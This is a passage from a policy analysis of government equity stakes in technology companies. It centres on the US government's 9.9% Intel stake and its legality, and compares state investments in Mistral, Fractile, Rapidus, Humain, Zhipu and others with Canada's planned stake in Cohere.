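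### Turning Intel's grants into shares

The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provided more than US$52 billion in grants and loan guarantees for the semiconductor industry. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) traces how Intel's part of the money became shares in the company. Paisner is an Intel shareholder suing to cancel the deal, so his account is partisan, but much of it rests on company filings.

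In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to grant Intel up to US$7.8 billion for factories in four states. The department would pay as Intel reached construction milestones, and could stop paying if Intel failed to finish a project on time. Intel had also won up to US$3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received US$2.2 billion of the factory money and claimed another US$850 million.

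Intel had lost US$19 billion in 2024 and was then slowing construction in Ohio. President Donald Trump had told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had hinted that he might withhold grants.

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. The two met at the White House four days later, and Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10% of the company. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays what WIRED magazine found in court documents about the following days. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary sent to the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said he could not predict the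 consequences.

According to the board's minutes, the directors found the proposed terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later, on 22 August. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated improvements, including the immediate release of the grants. Even if it did, Intel could still have been under threat.

### What Washington received

Intel had to report the terms of its deal with the government to the American securities regulator. Its *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the government agreed to pay US$8.87 billion, including US$5.7 billion in factory grants and almost US$3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average of US$20.47 each. Trump valued the shares at about US$11 billion that month, or roughly US$25.40 each, which would mean the government got them at a discount of about a fifth.

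Officials and reporters usually describe the stake as 10%. Paisner's complaint puts it at 9.9% of the shares that existed in June 2025. The government's portion is about 9% when the new shares are also counted.

Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, where a third party holds them until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the shares still in escrow for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. For example, if the government failed to pay US$1 billion, which corresponds to 50 million shares, it would keep the cash and still receive 25 million shares, worth US$625 million at US$25 each. If it paid, it would receive all 50 million shares, worth US$1.25 billion, for a net gain of US$250 million. At any share price below US$40, the government would do better financially by not paying, although the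 armed forces presumably want the chips.

Washington also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at US$20 each within five years. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51%. At the early November 2026 share price of US$56, the government would then gain about US$8.7 billion, mostly at the expense of the other shareholders, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep control of its factories.

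The government gets no board seat and no special access to information, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). Its shares carry votes, although Lutnick had said beforehand that they would not. The Commerce Department has to cast those votes as Intel's board recommends, but it can vote freely on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government.

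The agreement also releases Intel, as far as the law allows, from its obligations under the factory grant. Before August 2025, the government could withhold money if Intel did not build what it had promised. When it became a shareholder, it lost most of its power to enforce those promises, at a time when Intel was delaying one of the largest factories.

### What the Intel stake is worth

On 22 June 2026 Intel's shares closed at a record US$140.94, which made the government's holding worth about US$61 billion. By 6 November the shares had fallen 60%, to US$56.28, and the holding was worth about US$24 billion. Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that the holding was still worth 2.75 times its cost, a paper gain of about US$15.5 billion.

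These figures cover all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow. The shares tied to the factory grants alone were worth about US$15.5 billion in November.

In July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." Even at June's record share price, the gain over the contract price was about US$52 billion. The government could not have collected that gain, because the agreement barred the Commerce Department from selling any shares for a year, until late August 2026. Since then it has been able to sell only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells shares to many investors.

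The rise is weak evidence that state ownership helped Intel. Phillips notes that the chip designers Arm and Marvell also reached records in June and then fell by 60% and 55%, so investors' changing hopes for AI probably explain much of the movement. Nvidia bought Intel shares at US$23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, which suggests that the price Washington paid was low but not absurdly so.

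### Quantum computing and other stakes

The Commerce Department later asked for equity when it awarded new money. In December 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to US$150 million in xLight, a start-up developing chipmaking technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Take $150 Million Stake in Chip Startup Led by Gelsinger* (2025). xLight's executive chairman, Pat Gelsinger, ran Intel when it won its grants.

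A larger set of deals followed on 21 May 2026, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with nine companies for US$2.013 billion. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot do. Governments often list both quantum computers and AI as strategic technologies, though quantum computers are not AI systems.

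IBM is to receive US$1 billion for a new quantum chip foundry and GlobalFoundries US$375 million for another, according to Manufacturing Dive. The other seven companies are Atom Computing, Diraq, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti. Particle News' *US announces 2 billion quantum funding package with government equity stakes* lists about US$100 million for each except Diraq, which leaves roughly US$38 million for Diraq.

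| Recipient | Federal money | Stake | Legal basis | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | US$8.9 billion | 9.9% | CHIPS Act grants, converted | Votes with the board on most matters; warrants |
| xLight | Up to US$150 million | Depends on final terms | CHIPS Act research funds | Depend on final terms |
| IBM | US$1 billion | Minority | CHIPS Act | Non-controlling |
| GlobalFoundries | US$375 million | About 1% | CHIPS Act | Non-controlling |
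| Seven quantum computing firms | About US$638 million in total | Minority | CHIPS Act | Non-controlling |

The entries for IBM and GlobalFoundries are less certain than the others. Manufacturing Dive mentions stakes only in the seven smaller companies, while Particle News, an aggregator, reports stakes in all nine and is the source for the 1% figure. Letters of intent normally commit neither side, so the sums for xLight and the quantum companies are plans until the department signs final awards.

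The Commerce Department says it is taking equity to improve the taxpayer's return, according to Intelligence Community News' *Commerce Department signs letters of intent to advance quantum computing*. Quantum companies that dislike the terms can decline the money because they don't have it yet, whereas Intel was already relying on its grants when the government changed the terms.

### Revenue shares and golden shares

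Some American deals give the state a financial interest or a say in a company without an equity stake. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. This resembles a tax on those sales. The government collects money even if the company makes a loss, but it owns nothing it could sell later.

A golden share mainly gives its holder control, typically through a veto over decisions such as closing a plant or moving the headquarters, and may be worth almost nothing as an investment. Germany's planned one-euro stake in Cohere is also mainly about control. Fortune (2025) reports that Washington took a golden share in U.S. Steel when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy the firm. In the same period, the Defense Department made a conventional investment, spending US$400 million on preferred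 shares in MP Materials, which mines the rare-earth minerals used in magnets and electronics.

### The proposals for OpenAI and its rivals

The US government does not appear to own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, but Trump and OpenAI both raised the possibility in 2026. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named all three, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under the plan circulating at the time, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of such companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for any of these proposals.

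A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also suggesting that every leading AI company contribute 5%. No agreement seems to have followed by early December.

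IBM develops its own AI models, but the federal money is for quantum chips, so any stake that came with it would have little to do with IBM's AI work.

At the US$850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, 5% of OpenAI would be worth US$42.5 billion. Canada has promised up to US$1.14 billion for a similar percentage of Cohere, whereas OpenAI would be giving its shares away. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) notes that AI firms faced scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and over whether Americans would benefit from the industry's high valuations. Giving shares to the government that writes the industry's rules could look like an attempt to win its goodwill.

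One advantage of Altman's version over Ottawa's approach is that the government would take the same percentage from each company, so it would have less reason to favour one developer over another, and officials would not have to choose which company to back. The government would still gain from rules that raised the whole industry's profits.

### Whether the Intel deal is legal

Paisner filed his suit in Delaware in March 2026 on Intel's behalf, against its directors and the Commerce Department. The department moved the case to federal court the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel has asked the court to dismiss the suit, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

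His main argument is that no law lets the Commerce Department own shares in Intel. The CHIPS Act authorises grants and loan guarantees and does not mention equity. The administration reads the Act as letting it set conditions on the money, including that the company hand over shares.

Other legislation supports Paisner's reading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, points out that Congress has expressly given a few agencies the power to take equity, including the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. Congress would hardly have needed those provisions if a general power to award grants already included the power to demand shares. Intel warned investors in a filing that a branch of government might later find the deal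 "unauthorized, void or voidable".

The argument that Intel got nothing in return is weaker. Paisner says Washington only paid what Intel had earned or was entitled to, and he quotes Trump's boast, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". But at the end of June 2025 Intel had claimed only US$850 million of the remaining factory money. Most of the US$5.7 billion still depended on milestones, and Intel was slowing construction. Intel therefore benefited from getting the cash early and without those milestones, though perhaps not enough to justify giving up 9.9% of the company.

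He also objects that the voting agreement benefits the directors personally, because it obliges a very large shareholder to support their re-election. He argues in the complaint that the board could have issued non-voting shares instead, which would have kept the government equally passive without strengthening the directors' position against other shareholders.

If Paisner wins, the court could cancel the shares, and the government would lose a holding worth US$24 billion in November. The effects could reach much further, since there are about 30 such deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and many rest on similarly broad readings of the law. According to the same article, Congress was considering updating the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to formally authorise equity stakes. The update would help with later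 deals more than with a contract signed in 2025.

### The economic objections

Intel made some of the clearest criticisms of its own deal when it had to list the risks for investors. Selling shares below the market price leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company, while a grant reduces the cost of building and running a factory. Intel warned that other governments might also try to convert their grants into shares. It made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned that having the US government as a major shareholder could bring extra restrictions abroad, such as those under foreign subsidy laws. Cohere also earns most of its revenue abroad and could face the same difficulty.

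Lutnick defended the deal as a better bargain for the public. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) reports that he said Washington would deliver money the Biden administration had already committed and "get equity in return for it". He has been right on paper so far, given the US$15.5 billion gain. But the Biden administration had expected factories for its money, and a fair accounting would weigh that gain against any factories Intel now builds late or not at all.

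The former Pentagon official accepts that the market may invest too little in things a country needs for its defence. American companies once led the world in rare-earth magnets, but the United States now depends on China for them. The official would let the government buy stakes in such industries, under rules from Congress that define a national security reason and forbid conflicts of interest. Without those rules, the official warns, Washington could play favourites or pick winners carelessly. In June, Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators told BetaKit he had a similar concern about "discretionary calls" by the government in Ottawa's plans.

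### Intel and Cohere compared

| | Intel, August 2025 | Cohere, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Grants already awarded | New federal investment |
| Maximum sum | US$8.9 billion | $1.6 billion (US$1.14 billion) |
| Stake | 9.9% | About 4.5%, estimated |
| Company | Listed on the stock market | Private |
| Terms | Published in a securities filing | Mostly undisclosed |
| Promises by the company | Released from most factory obligations | Five commitments, including jobs and computing |
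| Main aim | Secure chip supply, with an element of rescue | Growth and sovereign AI |

Washington gave Intel little beyond what it had already promised, so the deal helped rescue the company mainly by supplying cash sooner and with fewer conditions. Ottawa is offering Cohere new money, and Cohere was growing quickly when it accepted. Canada therefore takes more financial risk for each dollar of shares, but it has not had to threaten anyone, and private investors are buying alongside it.

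Canada also has a firmer legal basis for taking stakes than the United States. Parliament explicitly allowed the Canada Development Investment Corporation to buy shares in companies seven months before the Cohere announcement, whereas Congress has not explicitly given the Commerce Department that power.

American disclosure is better than Canada's, though the US government deserves little credit for it. Intel published the price, voting rules and warrants in its deal because listed companies must report important contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations article criticizes the administration for explaining few of its other deals.

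No published term of the Cohere deal would stop a foreign takeover. Ottawa could make one expensive with warrants like those in the Intel contract, which discourage Intel from selling its factories. The warrants would let Canada buy many more Cohere shares cheaply if control of the company passed abroad. They would also make Cohere less attractive to private investors, who often hope to sell their shares to a foreign buyer.

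## State stakes in AI firms in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Champagne was right that other countries have supported their own AI champions. France's public investment bank has owned part of Mistral AI, a Paris developer of language models, since 2023, and Saudi Arabia founded an AI company. But much of the money governments spend on shares in the AI industry goes to chips, data centres or foreign firms, partly because few countries have a company like Cohere to invest in. The Government of Canada says the country has one of only a handful of "frontier model companies" in the world.

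How a government invests largely determines who picks the company. A public investment bank employs professional investors, who hold shares in many firms and have some independence from ministers. Ministers direct a dedicated fund to buy shares in one industry. Sovereign wealth funds normally invest for profit, often abroad, though some also set up companies at home. A government can also take a tiny, inexpensive holding with special rights, mainly to influence the company.

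### France's stake in Mistral

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, lends to companies and buys shares in them, so it resembles Canada's BDC more than CDEV. A state body holds 49.18% of it alongside Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group, according to EPIC Bpifrance's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in April 2026 that the bank invests about €5 billion a year in equity. Of the 2025 total, about €550 million went to young technology companies, €2.5 billion to more mature businesses and €1.8 billion to private investment funds, according to the transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2026).

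Bpifrance (2025) lists Mistral among the AI companies it backed in 2023, along with Poolside, which develops models for writing software. In 2024 it also backed H, which develops AI agents. By the end of that year it had invested more than €1 billion directly in AI, though this total includes firms that only build some AI into their products.

The bank invested in Mistral's first two funding rounds but kept the amounts confidential, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. The French news site found this worrying because Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs, had helped finance Mistral and was reportedly a shareholder. His case resembles Patrick Pichette's in Ottawa, except that O had already left government and Pichette was about to join it.

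Bpifrance invested in Mistral again in September 2025, when the company raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, supplied €1.3 billion and received about 11% of the company. Bpifrance and at least six other investors supplied the remaining €400 million. Even if Bpifrance had paid all of that, it would have bought only about 3.4% of Mistral, on top of whatever it already owned.

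Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026, at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, and Bpifrance invested again, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Excluding the new cash, the company was worth at least €18 billion, about 50% more than a year earlier. Bpifrance has therefore made a good paper profit, but the valuation predates the autumn fall in AI shares, as Cohere's probably does.

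At an assumed $1.60 to the euro, Mistral is worth about $34 billion, close to the $35.7 billion Cohere would be worth if it completes its round. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the same inquiry in May that he was aiming for €1 billion of revenue by the end of the year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). If Mistral reaches that target, its September investors paid about 21 times revenue, compared with roughly 50 times for Cohere's. Ottawa seems to be paying much more per dollar of sales than Bpifrance did, although Mensch's figure was a target and Cohere's revenue figure is an outside estimate.

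### What France's shares allow it to do

Bpifrance's influence over the companies it invests in is mostly advisory. Caudoux gave the inquiry the example of free cloud credits, which American technology companies offer to start-ups to make them dependent on their services. He said Bpifrance warns its companies about this but, as a minority investor, can't stop them from accepting the credits.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked Mensch whether Americans could buy Mistral. He replied that the company turns down offers because it wants to stay independent and eventually list on a stock market. He said that venture capital firms held less than 30% of its shares, and that he would have been delighted to have European ones, but there weren't any. His answer relied on the owners' intentions, and he didn't mention any power Bpifrance might have to block a sale. France, like Canada,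 can screen foreign takeovers by law.

Mistral has done well compared with the French venture capital market in which Bpifrance invests. Caudoux said the value of French venture capital funds nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022 and then, on average, stopped growing. By May 2026, Mistral had about 1,000 employees and made about three-quarters of its sales in Europe. But it had also raised large sums from private investors in several countries, so it's hard to say how much of its success it owes to the French state.

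State purchases may help Mistral as much as the state's shareholding does. In May 2026 Caisse des Dépôts (2026) announced that 19 businesses in its group, including Bpifrance and the postal service, had formed a joint purchasing group to buy AI tools and computing power. Mistral is to supply almost 40,000 licences at first and could serve up to 100,000 users. Olivier Sichel, who runs Caisse des Dépôts, said support for French technology companies had to come through orders, especially public ones.

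The group that co-owns Bpifrance, a Mistral shareholder, is therefore also a large Mistral customer, and Bpifrance itself is among the buyers. Ottawa has much the same conflict with Cohere. The conflict matters less if the company has plenty of other customers, and Mensch estimated that public bodies worldwide accounted for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, including 10% from French ones. He nevertheless wanted more public orders in Europe, and wanted governments to concentrate them on AI companies instead of giving subsidies further down the chain.

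France also keeps some details of its state investments confidential. At another hearing of the Assemblée nationale, Alexis Zajdenweber, the official in charge of the state's shareholdings, confirmed that there is no public list of the funds in which Bpifrance has invested. He said such information is usually sensitive. The MP questioning him expected to receive the details, but only in confidence. Canada could likewise show MPs the Cohere contract in confidence while the company is still raising money, so that they could at least judge the terms, even if they couldn't discuss them in public.

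### Luxembourg and the European funds

Mistral has attracted public money from outside France too. Luxembourg put €10 million into the September round, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026). At the new valuation, that buys slightly less than 0.05% of the company. Such a small investment can hardly give Luxembourg much voting power or do much for Mistral's finances.

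Luxembourg's stake in Mistral may make more sense as part of a commercial relationship, since here too the state is both customer and shareholder. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had significant contracts with Luxembourg and was installing its software across the central government there, on a larger scale than in French ministries.

The Scaleup Europe Fund, one of the round's two co-leads, combines European Union money with private capital. EQT, a Swedish investment company, manages the fund. This separates the politicians who want European champions from the decision to invest in a particular one. In Cohere's case, a Crown corporation negotiated the purchase and the prime minister announced it.

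Some European governments also plan to support AI without taking stakes in companies. Luxembourg and six other countries want to combine their supercomputers with more than €800 million of private money in a joint research laboratory called Efai, according to Paperjam's *IA*. The laboratory is due to start work in 2027, but the countries have yet to agree on what each will contribute. A shared laboratory could serve researchers at many firms without any government having to choose one to back, but taxpayers would have no shares to sell if one of those firms became valuable.

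### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

Britain has a £500 million (about $950 million) fund for AI companies. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises investments at every stage, from a company's first funding to its later growth. The fund promises to match private venture capitalists' terms. It can also give companies up to a million hours on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, and help their staff get visas quickly.

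A million hours of computing is equivalent to running about 114 chips day and night for a year. That could be very useful to a young company testing an idea, but it would cover little of the training for a model meant to compete with OpenAI's. The investments are also small. The fund's website gives a range of £1 million to £10 million in one place and up to £20 million in another. At £20 million each, the fund could make 25 investments before it ran out of money.

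The fund announced three investments in less than three weeks in November 2026. On 5 November it gave money and computing time to Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). On 23 November it joined a government fund for national security technology in backing the defence company Agon (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). None of the three companies develops general language models, as Cohere and Mistral do.

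The third, Fractile, designs AI chips and is by far the most expensive. The fund invested in it alongside the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The fund had already bought a stake in another chip start-up in August, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026).

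Before the Fractile announcement, the *Telegraph* reported that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds" in a round of about US$700 million. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeats the report and gives a valuation of US$6.5 billion, or £4.8 billion. The reported sum is hard to reconcile with the fund's rules. An investment of £200 million would use two-fifths of the fund's money and be ten times the highest limit on its website, which is £20 million. It would buy about 4% of Fractile, compared with 0.4% for £20 million. The British Business Bank may have supplied most of the public money, or the *Telegraph* may have been wrong about the amount.

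Britain's approach is closer to Canada's planned Tech Growth Fund than to the Cohere investment. The Canadian fund has a similar mandate and about half as much money. Britain's approach spreads the risk over more companies, so one failure would matter less. But a £10 million investment can't do much for a company that needs billions to train its next model, so the British fund is better suited to finding future champions than to financing an existing one.

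### South Korea and Japan

South Korea launched a far larger fund, the National Growth Fund, in December 2025, with a target of 150 trillion won (about US$100 billion) over five years. Half is to come from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private sources. But the fund covers chips, batteries, biotechnology and other industries as well as AI, and the plan set aside only 15 trillion won for buying shares in companies directly. The rest was for loans, infrastructure and investments through other funds. The total target is nearly 90 times Ottawa's commitment to Cohere, but the portion for direct share purchases, which works in a similar way to that commitment, is about nine times as large and has to cover all of these industries.

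Rapidus, a chipmaker that a group of large Japanese companies founded in 2022, is trying to make some of the world's most advanced processors at a new factory in Hokkaido. Japan first gave it subsidies, then changed the law so that a government agency could buy its shares. In November 2025 the industry ministry planned to invest ¥100 billion (around US$650 million) by the following March. It also wanted a golden share with veto rights.

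Japan has helped model developers differently. Since 2024 its GENIAC programme has subsidised the computing power that Japanese companies and researchers need to train models. The programme supports several competing developers, but the government doesn't share in the profits if one succeeds. Rapidus needed a different kind of support because a chip factory costs billions before it sells anything, and no other company in Japan was attempting the same thing.

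### Gulf wealth funds and the companies they own

Gulf governments have the money to create AI companies themselves instead of waiting for private founders. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain builds data centres and develops Arabic language models. Because the state founded and owned Humain, there is hardly any need to ask the questions raised by Canada's 4.5% stake in Cohere, such as whether the government can prevent a foreign takeover. But the Saudi state committed itself before private investors had tested the idea with their own money.

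State and private ownership are harder to separate in the United Arab Emirates. The state-owned fund Mubadala is a shareholder in G42, an AI and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, and a senior member of the ruling family chairs the company. In April 2024 Microsoft paid US$1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. The deal gave a foreign technology company influence over a national champion, which is roughly what Canadian ministers hope to avoid at Cohere.

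Mubadala and G42 also founded MGX, an investment company, in 2024. Much of its investment is abroad, including in OpenAI, whose US$6.6 billion funding round it joined in October 2024. Such a stake may bring the Emirates profits and good relations with a leading developer, but it doesn't make OpenAI an Emirati national champion. Sovereign wealth funds' investments in American AI companies are therefore poor precedents for Ottawa's purchase, even when they are larger.

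MGX's biggest project in France gives the state fund control of infrastructure in another country. MGX is the majority shareholder in Campus IA, the company developing a site south-east of Paris for data centres with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. Bpifrance owns a minority stake and has a board seat. The company is mainly a land developer. It buys the site, arranges permits and electricity, and then sells plots to data centre builders, partly for cash and partly for shares in their projects.

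Bpifrance's Thierry Sommelet told the inquiry that his bank's task was to keep the headquarters in France, attract French and European builders, and secure some benefit for research and education. The project had signed an agreement to fund doctoral research at the École polytechnique. But nobody had yet signed up to build on the site, and European AI developers had no guarantee of better terms. Sommelet said that demand was three or four times what the site could supply and that most of it was American.

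Chatelain objected that public money was helping to build infrastructure in France that the country wouldn't own and that would mostly serve American or Emirati companies. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, thought France was giving away one of its few advantages, cheap low-carbon nuclear electricity. Caudoux answered that the state couldn't have paid for the whole project. He compared it to a foreign investor owning part of an airport or motorway, which local people can still use.

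The comparison with an airport works only if local companies can use the data centre. An airport normally has to serve any airline that meets its rules, whereas a data centre can rent all its space to one American customer for years. Mistral has taken a very small stake in Campus IA and expects to use part of the site, so it may well help at least one French developer. Sommelet also said Bpifrance's investment wasn't especially large, because it covered only the land company. Even so, France's position is similar to Canada's at the CoreWeave data centre in Ontario.

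### Chinese state funds and special shares

China uses both large funds and very small shareholdings. In January 2025 it set up a 60 billion yuan (about US$8 billion) national AI investment fund, partly financed by an older state fund for the chip industry. In March 2025 funds linked to the city of Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, and state-backed investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu followed within weeks.

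Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave its shareholders a market price for their stakes and, in time, a way to sell them. Zhipu is one of the closest foreign cases to Cohere, because governments bought minority stakes in a language model developer that private founders and investors had built. Each city that invested had reason to want Zhipu's offices and research centres for itself, as Canada and Germany may with Cohere's.

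The small shareholdings work differently. In April 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The purchase brought in little money. ByteDance has since become one of China's leading AI developers, but at the time the government was probably most interested in what the company's news and video apps showed people. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but ByteDance depends on the government's goodwill and is unlikely to ignore him.

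Germany's planned one-euro stake in Cohere is a similarly cheap way to gain influence. In both cases, the size of the government's holding is a poor guide to how much influence it has. But Berlin would have to rely on a contract it could enforce in court, whereas Beijing has many informal ways to pressure a company.

### How Canada's stake compares

The table includes stakes in chips and data centres for comparison, but only Cohere, Mistral, Zhipu, Humain and ByteDance develop language models.

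| Government and company | Sum | Share | Channel | Control | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Cohere (2026) | Up to $1.6 billion | About 4.5%, estimated | Crown corporation | Unknown | Maximum sum and company's promises, but not share or rights |
| France, Mistral (since 2023) | Confidential in the first two rounds | Unknown | Public investment bank | Generally limited to advice | Which rounds it joined |
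| Luxembourg, Mistral (2026) | €10 million | About 0.05% | The state itself | Negligible voting power | Sum |
| Britain, Fractile (2026) | Press reports only | Unknown | Dedicated fund and public bank | Unknown | The investment itself |
| Japan, Rapidus (plan of 2025) | ¥100 billion | Minority | Government agency | Golden share | Sum and main right |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain (2025) | Not comparable | Full ownership at launch | Sovereign wealth fund | Full | Owner |
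| Chinese cities, Zhipu (2025) | Part of rounds worth more than 1 billion yuan | Minority | City investment funds | Unknown | More since the stock market listing |
| China, ByteDance subsidiary (2021) | Very small | 1% | State-backed investor | One of three directors | Share and director |
| France, Campus IA data centres | Modest, according to Bpifrance | Minority | Public investment bank | Board seat | Partial |
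| United States, Intel (2025) | US$8.9 billion | 9.9% | Government department | Votes with the board on most matters | Contract terms |

Other governments also invest directly in AI companies, but none in the table is known to have committed as much as Canada to a minority stake in a domestic language model developer. Canada's $1.6 billion commitment is nearly twice what Bpifrance invested in all young technology companies in 2025 and about 1.7 times Britain's entire Sovereign AI fund. Bpifrance could have matched it only by supplying about a third of Mistral's latest round, which is unlikely because three other investors led it. The American government's stake in Intel is much bigger, but Intel is a chipmaker rather than a language model developer.

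The 4.5% of Cohere that Canada would own is less remarkable than the price. It is an ordinary holding for an investor in a large private company, and ASML owns a larger share of Mistral. The price is high because Canada is buying into an expensive company late, after private investors have made most of their gains. France first invested in Mistral in the company's first few months, when the same share would have cost far less.

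Luxembourg invested in its own name and the US Commerce Department took Intel's shares itself, while Ottawa is investing through a Crown corporation. Canada's ministers were more visibly involved than France's usually are when Bpifrance buys shares, but Champagne could fairly point to other governments that have bought stakes directly.

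## The case for state-backed champions, tested against past results

Other governments buy stakes too, but that doesn't show whether the policy works. Ministers defend it on four grounds: growing companies can't raise enough money in Canada, too many of them leave, the country depends on foreign AI, and the public should share in the profits. Each argument has some truth, though Cohere is often not the best example of it.

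### The shortage of Canadian money

The financial argument for state-backed champions starts from the scale-up capital gap. Companies that can't raise enough in Canada stay small or turn to foreign investors, who may want them to move. Supporters argue that the state should fill the gap if private investors in Canada won't.

Jack Newton, a critic of the policy, supplies good evidence for the premise. He runs Clio, a British Columbia legal software company that investors last valued at US$5 billion. In *Government should not pick winners, Clio CEO says*, Balakrishnan (2026) reports his complaint that Clio has more foreign investors than Canadian ones. Newton said Canadian backers have preferred deals with an American lead investor, offered lower valuations and demanded stricter protection against losses. BDC warned the same week that start-ups rely too heavily on foreign capital.

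Solomon made a similar point in BetaKit's July *Q&A*, saying that funding rounds often lacked a lead investor and the government could play that role. But Cohere already had a lead investor, Schwarz. The Conservative MP Adam Chambers asked McIntyre what gap the government was trying to fill, given the size of Canada's pension funds and private investors' interest in technology. He argued that if the terms were good, they should have attracted enough private money.

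A defender of the deal could answer that much of the private money on offer was foreign, and that without Ottawa, Cohere might have sold the same shares to another foreign investor. This is reasonable, but it means accepting Chambers's point that money was available. The case for the stake then depends on whether it matters who owns Cohere.

The gap is easier to see among smaller companies. In August the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association urged Ottawa to open a $1 billion programme to invest public money in private venture funds, and a $750 million programme for companies in the early stages of growth. Axios' *Canada's VC industry hopes trade dispute sparks change* (2026) reports that the government had already budgeted for the larger programme but was not yet taking applications. Together they total $1.75 billion, only slightly more than the maximum Ottawa promised Cohere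 two months later.

### Companies that leave

In a November interview for BetaKit's podcast, which Riehl (2026) wrote up in *Q&A*, Solomon said that Canada plants the seed, fertilises it and grows the plant, and then someone else harvests it. The country loses the intellectual property and the headquarters. He presents equity stakes as part of the answer.

The examples he discussed are two chip companies founded by Ljubisa Bajic. Hemmadi (2026) traces both in *Toronto’s Taalas sells to AMD as AI inference market heats up*. Bajic founded Tenstorrent in Toronto in 2016. In January 2023 he handed the chief executive's job to Jim Keller, a well-known chip executive and early investor. That November the company, which had not been acquired, re-registered in the United States and moved its headquarters to Santa Clara, California. Three years later it was reportedly lobbying Ottawa for sovereign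 AI contracts.

Bajic's next company, Taalas, started in August 2023. It builds AI models directly into its chips, which it says saves a lot of computing and power, and its first product ran one version of a Meta model. Taalas raised US$228.6 million, including US$169 million in February 2026 from backers such as Quiet Capital and Fidelity. AMD offered US$2.9 billion for the company, nearly 13 times what investors had put in. Given how much Taalas had raised, it probably didn't sell for lack of funding.

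A deal like Cohere's might have helped keep Tenstorrent in Canada, but not Taalas. Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada. Tenstorrent would have broken such a promise, but AMD could buy Taalas without breaking one. Ottawa would also have had a financial reason to welcome the sale, because a 5% stake in Taalas would have brought it US$145 million. A government that invests for profit and also wants companies to stay Canadian has to decide which matters more when a buyer offers a high price.

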